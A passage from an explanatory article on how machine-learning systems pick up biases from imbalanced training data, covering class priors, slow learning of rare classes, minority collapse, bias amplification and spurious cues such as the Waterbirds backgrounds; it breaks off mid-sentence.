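# Cognitive biases that machine-learning systems learn from imbalanced training data

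## What frequency imbalance is and when relying on it is an error

Frequency imbalance means that some classes, facts, groups or combinations appear much more often than others in the data a machine-learning system learns from. Almost all real data is imbalanced, and a system trained on it learns the imbalance. This is mostly useful, because the common answer is usually right. It does harm when the system keeps giving the common answer in cases that call for a rare one. Researchers have borrowed the term "cognitive bias" from psychology for such errors. Applied to a machine, the term describes behaviour that systematically departs from a stated standard of correct judgement, and does not imply a human-like mind.

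A machine-learning system is a program built by fitting it to training examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example is usually an input with the right answer attached, such as a wrist scan marked "fracture" or "no fracture". The training distribution is the mix of inputs and answers in these examples, including how often each occurs. For each example, the program, or model, produces raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so logits of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. Another formula, the loss, measures how badly the model did. In its usual form, the loss is large when the model gave the right answer a low probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

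Imbalance affects the model through that average. Suppose 95 of every 100 scans show no fracture, and the scans are so blurred that they carry no information. The model can then do no better than give every scan the same probability of "no fracture", and the average loss is lowest when that probability is 95%. This is the model's prior, the probability it gives an answer before it takes the particular case into account, and the model has learned it from the data without anybody programming it.

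Language models work the same way. In pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word (more precisely, the next token, which is often only a piece of a word). Nobody has to label the examples, because the next word is already in the text. After "salt and" the next word is usually "pepper", so a model that gives "pepper" a high probability has a lower loss. Later fine-tuning, on a smaller set of examples or on human ratings, shapes how the model responds, but it starts from a model that has already learned from the frequencies in the pretraining text.

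### Four kinds of imbalance

The scans are an example of imbalance between classes, which are the answers a system must choose among. The 5% figure is plausible. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, a study published in June 2026, works through a scenario in which 5% of patients have a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist.

Facts also differ in frequency, and by much more. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted the claims that a program called Knext had extracted from a large body of books, news, weblogs and encyclopedia articles. The claim that a person may have eyes came up 934,721 times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen came up 1,568 times. Facts like the one about the spleen, which are individually rare but very numerous, make up the long tail.

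Frequency imbalance can occur between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is probably the largest source of training text for the big commercial models. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), one 2025 release was 42.08% English and 6.48% Russian, the next most common language.

The remaining kind of imbalance is in which things occur together. Each word in a pair may be common while the pair is rare, or common for a misleading reason. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "green banana" is a more likely word pair than "yellow banana". Balancing the counts of "banana", "green" and "yellow" would not fix this, because the imbalance is in how often the words appear together.

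### Reporting bias

How often people write about something differs from how often it happens, which Gordon and Van Durme call reporting bias. In roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Their most telling comparison is with accident statistics. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes. That works out to under three mentions for each motorcycle crash and over seven thousand for each plane crash. These figures are rough because the text was not only about that country and year, but correcting for this would not close so large a gap.

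Gordon and Van Durme trace the gap to two habits. People leave out what the listener already knows, following what the philosopher Paul Grice described as a maxim of conversation, to be as informative as necessary and no more. They also dwell on what interests them. Writers still mention brown hair more often than red, but they mention red hair far more than its real frequency would predict, so simply reversing the frequencies in text would not recover the real ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that impossible events hardly appear in text, so a model can separate the impossible from the possible quite well and still have trouble telling the likely from the unlikely.

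People also leave out details when they caption pictures. Someone posting a photograph might write "at the game today!" without mentioning that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images with their text, actually express where one object is relative to another. To test whether people omit such details out of habit or because they are hard to put into words, they had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under an older captioning project's instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a true negation and 2 contained a relation in time. When the instructions asked for these, the counts rose to 52 and 44.

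Evidence is mixed on whether scale corrects this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame a bias that smaller ones had amplified. Kamath and colleagues tested larger versions of OpenCLIP, a family of image-and-text models, and found that accuracy on spatial and temporal questions did not improve with scale. They offer a good explanation for the difference. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can combine a familiar colour and a familiar object even if the pair is rare, whereas a scene "before a game" looks nothing like one "before an exam".

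### When the common answer is the right one

How much weight a common answer deserves has an exact solution, Bayes' rule. In words: take the prior of the answer, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if that answer were right, and divide by how probable the evidence is overall. For a classifier, a system that sorts an input *x* into a class *y*, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes it in essentially this form:

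$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Odds are easier to work with when there are only two possible answers, and Kahneman and Tversky (1973) use them in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. The odds in favor of the first answer after seeing the evidence are O = Q × R, where Q is the prior odds and R is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first answer than under the second.

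A standard exercise illustrates the rule. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says it was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. So Q is 15/85, R is 80/20, and the odds on blue are 60/85, a probability of 41%. Green is still the better guess, despite the testimony. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue cabs and mistake 17 green ones for blue. Blue would be the better guess only if the witness were right more than 85% of the time.

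A system that answers "green" here is doing nothing wrong. To make as few mistakes as possible between two classes, the best rule is to pick whichever has a probability above one half, as *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) sets out. In a well-fitted model, the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn the product Q × R into a sum, so the prior adds a fixed amount to the score of the common answer.

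All this holds while new cases resemble the training data and the evidence is weak. Suppose the blue company buys cabs until it owns half the cabs in the city. The witness is as reliable as before, but Q is now 1 and the probability of blue is 80%. A system with the old 15% built in will still answer "green". Researchers call such a change prior shift or label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier used during a disease outbreak. The illness looks the same as before but is much more common, so the classifier's results should change accordingly. Reporting bias can cause the same error even when the world stays the same, because the proportions in the text never matched those in the world.

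If the proportions stay the same but a camera records the cab's number plate, that evidence would be next to impossible if the cab were green, so R is enormous and the 15% hardly matters. Kahneman and Tversky point out that, strictly, one may ignore the base rate (their term for how common an outcome is) only when one expects to be infallible. Otherwise, the prior should count for less as the evidence improves. A system that answers "green" when the plate is clearly visible gives the prior too much weight, even if the prior is accurate.

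The common answer can also be wrong when one kind of mistake does more harm than another, even if every probability is right. In the scaphoid scenario, the scan detects 85% of real fractures and correctly clears 75% of sound wrists. After a positive scan, the chance of a fracture is only about 15%, because sound wrists are far more common. "No fracture" is therefore the likelier answer, and a system built to minimise the number of mistakes will give it. But the odds against a fracture are about 5.6 to 1, so the doctor should treat if missing a fracture does more than 5.6 times the harm of treating a sound wrist.

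### What psychologists mean by a cognitive bias

In psychology, cognitive biases are systematic errors of reasoning that lead people to flawed conclusions and wrong decisions, roughly as Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2017) define them in *The moral foundations of illusory correlation*. "Systematic" means that the errors tend in one direction. Psychologists commonly link these biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that work well most of the time. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review from a psychology perspective, describes a shortcut as becoming a bias when people keep using it after conditions change. Something similar happens to a classifier under prior shift.

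Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to the prior. Most people given the cab problem answer 80%, the reliability of the witness, as *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* recounts. Kahneman and Tversky had shown the effect in an experiment on professions. They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. For any sketch, the odds in the second group should have been 5.44 times those in the first, so if the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%. People used the prior correctly when they had no sketch, answering 30% and 70%, but they ignored it when they read a sketch written to give no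 clue to the man's profession, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Illusory correlation is the perception of a link between two things that do not go together. *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation* (Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, 2009) describes the classic experiment, which David Hamilton and Robert Gifford ran in 1976. People read about 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of Group A, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of the smaller Group B. Although the proportions were identical, people rated Group B lower and remembered some of Group A's bad acts as Group B's. When bad acts are more common than good ones, the effect reverses and the smaller group looks better, so the effect depends on the acts being rare, not bad. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia repeated the design with 240 students in Barcelona. The true share of bad acts was 31% in both groups, but the students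 estimated it at 44% for the larger group and 52% for the smaller.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Hamilton and Gifford thought that rare things attract attention, and that a rare act by a member of a rare group attracts the most. Klaus Fiedler proposed in 1991 that memory loss is enough to explain the effect, without any special attention. As people forget details, their estimates for both groups drift towards an even split, and they drift further for the group of which people saw fewer examples. The Barcelona figures partly support him, since both estimates are too high and the smaller group's is higher. But drift towards an even split cannot push an average above 50%, and the smaller group's is 52%. Sherman and colleagues think there are several causes. The difference matters for machines because Fiedler's mechanism could affect any learner that sees few examples of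 a group, while Hamilton and Gifford's depends on human attention.

### How far the word fits a machine

"Bias" has two other senses that are easily confused with this one. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, describes statistical bias in its guidance on AI bias as a systematic distortion that makes a result unrepresentative, unlike random error, which balances out on average. A data set can be biased in this way before anyone trains a model on it. Social prejudice means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. Either can occur without the other. Google's machine-learning course describes housing data from the 1960s whose prices reflect the discriminatory lending of the time. A model could match those prices without any statistical error and would reproduce the discrimination. A model that answers "green cab" too often makes a systematic error but doesn't treat any social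 group worse.

Whether a machine can have a bias depends on what the word means. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and allows a blameless sense in which a coin or a weather-forecasting method can be biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this sense. The dispute over the word does not affect measurements of models, but those measurements do depend on naming the standard. "Green" is correct by the old proportions of cabs and an error by the new ones, so a charge of bias cannot be checked unless the standard is stated.

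A model that relies too much on a frequent answer errs in the opposite direction from the people in both human examples, who give the common thing too little weight or the rare thing too much. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, likewise argue that people notice and remember rare events, and so overestimate the size of minorities. A model that answers "green" with the number plate in view gives the common answer too much weight. Researchers have also found human-like biases in language models, but this error is closer to the reverse of base-rate neglect.

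## How uneven class counts shift a classifier's answers

The prior that a classifier learns from its training data gives the common classes a fixed head start. In a classifier that has fitted the data well, the logit of class *y* for an input *x* is

$$s_y(x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) + c(x)$$

The first term measures how probable this input would be if *y* were the right class. The second term is the logarithm of the class's share of the training data. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the logits become probabilities. A rare class has a small p(y), which makes log p(y) a large negative number, so its logit starts lower than a common class's, whatever the input.

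Suppose a rare class makes up 5% of the training data and a single common class makes up the rest. The prior odds of the rare class are then 5/95. Now take an input that is ten times as probable under the rare class as under the common one. This multiplies the odds by 10, to about 0.53. The rare class therefore has a probability of only 34%, so the classifier still gives the common class as its answer.

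If both classes had been equally common, the same evidence would have produced odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Adding log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to the rare class's logit raises the 34% to 91% without retraining. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) builds a remedy on this correction. Without the correction, the classifier picks the rare class only when the evidence favours it by more than 19 to 1. For a class that makes up one example in a thousand, the evidence must favour it by more than 999 to 1.

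The 34% is correct for new cases that arrive in the training proportions, and the 91% is correct where the two classes are equally common. The 91% is also the figure to use if mistakes on each class should count equally. Menon and colleagues measure this with the balanced error, which is the average of the two classes' error rates. A classifier that always gives the common answer is wrong in only 5% of cases overall, but its balanced error is 50% because it gets every rare case wrong. Picking the class under which the input is most probable minimises the balanced error, and this choice does not depend on the training proportions.

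Real networks follow the formula only approximately. Their probabilities are often too extreme, so Menon and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor that they tune on separate data. The shift also does not always appear in the same part of the network. Menon's team trained the same network on sets of images in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. With one standard training algorithm, the common classes ended up with larger weights in the network's last layer. With another, Adam, the size of the weights was unrelated to class frequency, or the rarer classes even had larger weights, although the balanced error was similar. The size of these weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a network favours its common classes.

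### Why rare classes learn late

The formula describes a classifier that has finished learning, but rare classes have a second disadvantage during training. Training computes a gradient, which gives how to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss fastest. Every example counts equally in that average, so at the start, when the model is about equally bad at every class, a class with 95% of the examples supplies about 95% of the gradient.

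*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent learns rare classes more slowly, starting with a simple case where each class has one adjustable number. If class *k* has a share π of the data and the step size is α, each training step multiplies the remaining error on that class by (1 − απ). With a step size of 1, ten steps reduce the error on a 95% class to practically nothing, while a 5% class still has 60% of its original error. Bigger steps would help the rare class, but they would soon make the common class overshoot. For a somewhat richer case, where all the examples of a class are identical, the paper proves that the loss on a class falls roughly as 1/(πt), where *t* is training time. A class with a nineteenth of the examples then needs about nineteen times as long to reach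 the same loss.

Slow learning of rare classes is a larger problem in language than the two-class case suggests. When rare examples make up only 1% of the data, slow progress on them barely affects the average loss. But word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the hundredth a hundredth as often. There are so many rare words that together they make up much of any text, and there is no real majority class.

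Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 and grouped the words it had to predict by frequency, with each group covering about 10% of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while the Adam optimizer made progress on every group. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a rare class's small gradient no longer leads to a small step.

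To check that imbalance was responsible, rather than something else about language, the researchers altered a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and stamping a barcode in the corner. Half the data now belonged to very rare classes. Gradient descent almost completely failed to learn that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. The failure occurred even when every training step used the entire data set, so it wasn't just because rare examples seldom came up. It also depends on the inputs, since gradient descent can learn all the classes equally fast despite the imbalance if every example is unrelated to every other.

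Adam does not remove the delay in every setting. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer a model must train to reach a given accuracy on a minority than to reach it overall. In one experiment, they used a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and cut one class from 5,000 images to 50. Reaching 90% accuracy on that class took between 145% and 450% more training than reaching 90% overall. Of the seven networks they tested, the largest had the shortest delay and the smallest had the longest. There was no delay when they kept 80% of the class's images. In preliminary tests, a variant of Adam and a method based on decision trees showed the same pattern.

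These results are compatible with those of Kunstner and colleagues, who found that Adam does much better than gradient descent on rare classes, not that it learns rare and common classes equally well. But they mean that the training algorithm is only part of the explanation. The minority's share of the data is also only part of it. In two other tests by Bachoc and colleagues, the minority was about 3% of the data, but the extra training was 45% for bluish satellite images and 416% for high-income women in census records.

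The delay matters in practice because developers often stop training when overall accuracy looks good. In a two-class image task with a 3% minority, Bachoc and colleagues reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but needed 140 to reach 99% on the minority. When the model began from a solution fitted to the majority alone, it needed 600. The model's internal numbers at that starting point differed from the final ones by only about 0.6% of their overall size, but training was very slow because the gradients between the two points are tiny.

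Stopping training early therefore adds an error to the effect of the prior. The 2.94 in the worked example remains however long training lasts, and it is correct as long as new cases arrive in the same proportions as the training data. A model that has not yet learned to recognize the rare class is wrong even when the proportions match, but more training can fix that.

### When rare classes merge

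Under strong imbalance, a network can lose the ability to tell its rare classes apart. The last layer of a typical classifier holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each class. The earlier layers turn the input into another vector, and the class's score, or logit, measures how closely the two vectors align. When all classes are equally common, long training spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.

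Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what happens to this arrangement when some classes have many more examples than others. Whole networks are too complicated to analyse, so they kept the last layer and treated everything below it as freely adjustable, within a limit on overall size. In this simplified model, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows. The researchers proved that the vectors converge as the ratio of common to rare examples grows without limit, and their numerical calculations showed that the vectors become identical past a certain finite ratio. They named this minority collapse.

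The effect also appeared in real networks trained on two sets of small images with ten classes each. Some classes kept all 5,000 or 6,000 of their examples, while the rest were all cut by the same factor. The rare classes' vectors merged once the imbalance was large enough, and in a direct comparison the simplified model predicted the merging point well. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, which left five or six images per rare class, accuracy on new images of the rare classes fell.

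Rare classes can collapse together, so that the network gives them all the same probability whatever the input. This happens because common classes dominate the average loss. Standard training also penalises large weights, which limits how far the network can separate the classes overall, and separating the common ones reduces the loss most. After a collapse, the network may still identify an image as belonging to one of the rare classes, but it can't distinguish between them.

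This collapse is harder to repair than the shift in the prior. Adding a constant to a rare class's logit makes the network choose that class more often, but it cannot separate two classes whose vectors are identical. Complete collapse is probably uncommon in ordinary data sets. Fang and colleagues mention real data sets with ratios of about eight to one, for scene photographs, and more than a hundred to one, for language, both well short of a thousand to one. But they also found that the rare classes' vectors are closer together than the common ones' even before they merge, so rare classes are easier to confuse with one another at milder ratios too.

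### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

A classifier can also give the common answer more often than that answer appears in the training data. This is called bias amplification, and it can happen even when every probability the classifier assigns is exactly right.

Suppose 60% of the training examples belong to class A and 40% to class B, and the inputs are as uninformative as the blurred scans, so a well-fitted classifier gives every input a 60% probability of A. Classifiers normally pick the likelier answer, so this one would answer A every time, turning a 60/40 split in the data into 100/0 in the output. If it instead picked at random in proportion to its probabilities, the output would stay 60/40, but the classifier would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) instead of 60%.

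*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training set labels twice as many of them nurses as doctors, a classifier that minimises errors will label all of them nurses. But networks trained until they fit every training label often behave like samplers when they are uncertain, even though they formally pick the top answer. If such a network has memorised a two-to-one mixture of labels for similar pictures, it labels new ones in close to the same ratio.

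The best-known measurement comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They trained a model on labelled photographs to predict the activity shown and who or what takes part in it. In the training set's cooking pictures, the cook was a man in 33% and a woman in the rest. In the model's predictions, the share of men fell to 16%. The gap between women and men therefore grew from about 34 percentage points to 68 (the paper gives the first figure as 33%).

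Cooking was an extreme case. To measure the overall effect, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that was more common for each activity in the training data and calculated how much its share increased in the predictions. The average increase over 212 activities was 5 percentage points, and amplification occurred for 46% of them. The effect was stronger where the training data was more lopsided, averaging about 7 points for activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the people. The study established that a model can be more lopsided than its data, but its figures describe image models from 2017 and are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

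Forced choice explains much, but not all, of this result. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) repeated the task and measured amplification in the model's top answers and in the probabilities behind them. Amplification averaged 9.7 points in the top answers and 3.2 points in the probabilities. When they adjusted the probabilities to nearly remove amplification there, 6.7 points remained in the top answers. So roughly two thirds of the effect came from having to pick one answer, and a third from probabilities that were too lopsided. They suspect, but did not prove, that overfitting made the probabilities lopsided, because they became more extreme as the model began to memorise its training examples.

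### What the measures count

Zhao and colleagues' score shows that women and cooking appear together too often in the predictions, but not why. The model may use a stove to predict that the person is a woman, or use the person's gender to predict that she is cooking. Later researchers therefore use directional measures. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) use one that fixes the group and measures how the predicted class changes.

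Suppose 20% of the pictures of women and 10% of the pictures of men show cooking, but the model predicts cooking in 25% of the women's pictures and 6% of the men's. The women's share has risen by 5 points and the men's has fallen by 4. Both changes widen the gap, so both count as positive, and the score is their average, 4.5 points. A score of zero means only that the model is as lopsided as the data, which may be very lopsided. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the directional idea to image captions, where measures designed for classifiers do not work.

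*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) connects amplification to particular kinds of mistake in the automated scoring of students' work, where English learners are a minority in the training data. It measures amplification as the gap between the groups in the model's scores minus the gap in the real scores. A group's share of high scores from the model equals its real share, plus its undeserved high scores, minus the deserved ones it missed. Amplification therefore arises when other students receive more undeserved high scores and English learners miss more deserved ones.

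A classifier therefore amplifies an imbalance only if it makes mistakes and those mistakes favor one class. In the 60/40 example, sampling produces more errors than always answering A (48% against 40%), but it mistakes A for B exactly as often as B for A, so the errors cancel in the totals.

### Which models amplify more

To find out what controls the effect, Hall and colleagues built image tasks in which they could set the imbalance. They randomly split the classes of an existing image collection into two halves, "positive" and "negative", and inverted the colours of some pictures, more often in the negative half. Inversion had nothing to do with a picture's content, but an inverted picture was more likely to be negative. When inversion was equally common in both halves, there was no bias to amplify, and when it identified the answer perfectly, the bias could not increase further. Between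 these extremes, the models consistently amplified the bias.

Very small models amplified the bias most, probably because they could detect an inverted picture but little else. Amplification fell as the models grew, then rose again in the largest. It was low with very little training data, probably because the models hadn't learned the association, and beyond a certain point more data also reduced it. Among larger models, the more overconfident ones amplified the bias more, but among smaller models they amplified it less. These networks were small by current standards, so the size at which amplification was lowest doesn't directly apply to today's models.

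Early in training, the models relied on inversion, which is easy to see, and amplified the bias heavily. The amplification declined as they learned to recognise the objects. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, training models to say whether a picture was inverted, with the object as the hint. These models reduced the bias early in training. The researchers also blended two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied the strength of each. Models amplified the bias when the group was easier to see and reduced it when the class was. Uneven counts therefore distort a model's answers most when a feature correlated with the answer is easier to detect than the answer itself.

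Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, provide a mathematical account, but of a different quantity. They compare how much worse a model does on one group than on the other, first when a single model learns from both groups together and then when each group has its own model:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{error gap between groups, one joint model}}{\text{error gap between groups, separate models}}$$

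A ratio above 1 means that training on both groups together widened the gap, and a ratio below 1 means that it narrowed the gap. The researchers calculated the ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalises large weights, and added a step that let them vary the model's size.

In their theory, a model amplifies the gap when it has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than examples and the inputs also have more features than there are examples. The effect is especially strong in large models when the number of features is close to the number of examples. In one set of calculations, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, and did so more with a weaker penalty or longer training. Models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced the gap, and did so more as training went on. With a strong penalty or very short training, the ratio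 stayed near 1 for both kinds of model.

In this theory, amplification can occur even when the two groups are the same size and no feature is misleading, as long as the groups differ in some other way, such as how their features relate to the answer.

Training on both groups together can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of red and green digit images, deliberately mislabelling 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did noticeably worse than one trained only on red. A network trained on both did about equally well on each colour, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to the green digits. The theory is for linear models and idealised, normally distributed data, so its predictions for modern networks are less certain, even though they agreed with this experiment.

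The studies seem to conflict over how long to train. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training to help the minority, and Hall and colleagues found that amplification mostly declined with training. In Subramonian and colleagues' theory, however, it grows with training in large models. Much of the conflict arises because they measured different things. Bachoc and colleagues mainly tracked accuracy on the training examples, Hall and colleagues the mix of answers on new ones, and Subramonian and colleagues the gap in error between groups. A model can keep improving on the rare examples it has seen without improving equally on new ones. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that large models may pick up misleading correlations. No training time is best for every purpose, so a developer has to check the measure that matters for the application.

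### Amplification in generative models

Recent tests suggest that generative models do not always amplify the group differences found in real data. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ten models with three real data sets, including US health surveys. It splits the difference between two groups into separate effects, such as the direct effect of group membership and the effect of background factors correlated with it, then checks whether each effect is larger, smaller or reversed in the model. The models amplified 15% to 44% of the effects and weakened or reversed the rest.

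Models from the same developer were not reliably alike. The most similar pair, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different companies. Generative models learn from general text, not from these particular data sets, so this comparison measures how far they depart from survey data about the world. Some of those departures may already have been in the text. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how far models exaggerated the proportions in their own training data.

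How a generative model chooses its words matters just as the choice between picking and sampling does in a classifier. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained a language model on data that included its own output. Toxic language and repetition grew over the rounds. They grew much less when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. (Fine-tuning on human preferences can sharpen the probabilities themselves, which makes even sampled output less varied.)

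Retraining of this sort matters because people publish model outputs online, where developers may collect them as training data for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far the bias can then drift. If each newly trained model adds at most δ to the bias of its own training data, and every round brings in *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, the total amplification never exceeds

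$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Amplification is at most twice that of a single round when people and the model supply equal numbers of examples, and at most ten times when the model supplies nine examples for each human one. This limit is no longer guaranteed if no new human examples arrive.

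## How a cue that usually accompanies the answer replaces it

Combinations of class and background can be imbalanced even when each class and each background is equally common. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs shows 500 waterbirds, 475 of them on water, and 500 landbirds, 475 of them on land. A model can then label 95% of the photographs correctly using the background alone.

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut when the model relies on it instead of what makes the answer right. Moving a duck into a forest does not turn it into a landbird, so background and answer are associated without one causing the other. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) traces several of AI's most serious failures to the difference between association and causation.

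### The Waterbirds data set

The best-known example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The resulting data set, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. The approximate sizes of the other groups follow from these figures:

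| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy of a model that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |

A model that uses only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, would be 0%. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the model would be right half the time.

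Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the background-only model would score 95%. An average of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises birds. After one pass through the training data, the network's average was already 93.8% but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, so it behaved much like the background-only model.

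Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in this data set, so the prior probably adds to the errors on waterbirds shown against land.

### Why training picks up the cue early

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a cue can improve accuracy as long as new cases resemble the training data. But in Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so a model could classify every image correctly without using the background.

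In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models use the cue even then. Their simplest case has two inputs. The true feature is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The cue is also +1 or −1, but it matches the answer only with probability *p*. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results.

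If both weights start at zero, every example has the same loss, and the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how well its input agrees with the answer on average. This average is 1 for the true feature and *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, for the cue. When *p* is 95%, the cue's average is 0.9, so after one step the cue counts nine tenths as much as the true feature. If the cue's values were ten times as large, its weight after that step would be nine times the true feature's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified network, which at first learns the cue faster if the cue is strong enough to make up for the cases where it misleads.

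Later training removes this early dependence very slowly. Each example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer, so once the model fits the few exceptions too, they contribute almost nothing. In the two-input case, the cue's weight settles at a fixed value while the true feature's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time *t*. For cue values of +1 and −1 and a closely related loss, the ratio of the two eventually comes close to

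$$\frac{\text{weight of the cue}}{\text{weight of the true feature}} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\log t}$$

Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time, for example training for a million steps instead of a thousand. The ratio is larger when the cue is more reliable, and zero when *p* is one half.

To test whether uneven counts have this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with a cue that matched the answer and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones by ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

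The effect can be stronger when the true feature is also harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network trained on a task where the right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is the cue. The paper proves that the network first learns the cue, exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the answer and 0% on those where it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent.

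That proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When their share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the cue. Some remedies retrain only the last layer, so they depend on the earlier layers having already learned the true feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that such retraining can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading cues.

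### Why fitting the exceptions does not remove the cue

The Waterbirds network correctly labelled all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land but did badly on new ones. Explaining this requires knowing which of the many possible fits to the data training produces. For linear models, if some set of weights fits every example, long training with the usual loss leads towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of the right answer. This is called the max-margin solution, where the margin is that score.

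Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. Fitting all the Waterbirds pictures from the birds alone would therefore take larger weights than fitting only the 240 or so exceptions. It is cheaper to let the cue handle the common pictures and to use small weights on the birds for the rest. If *r* is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for everything, and the cue is +1 or −1, then the cue's weight satisfies

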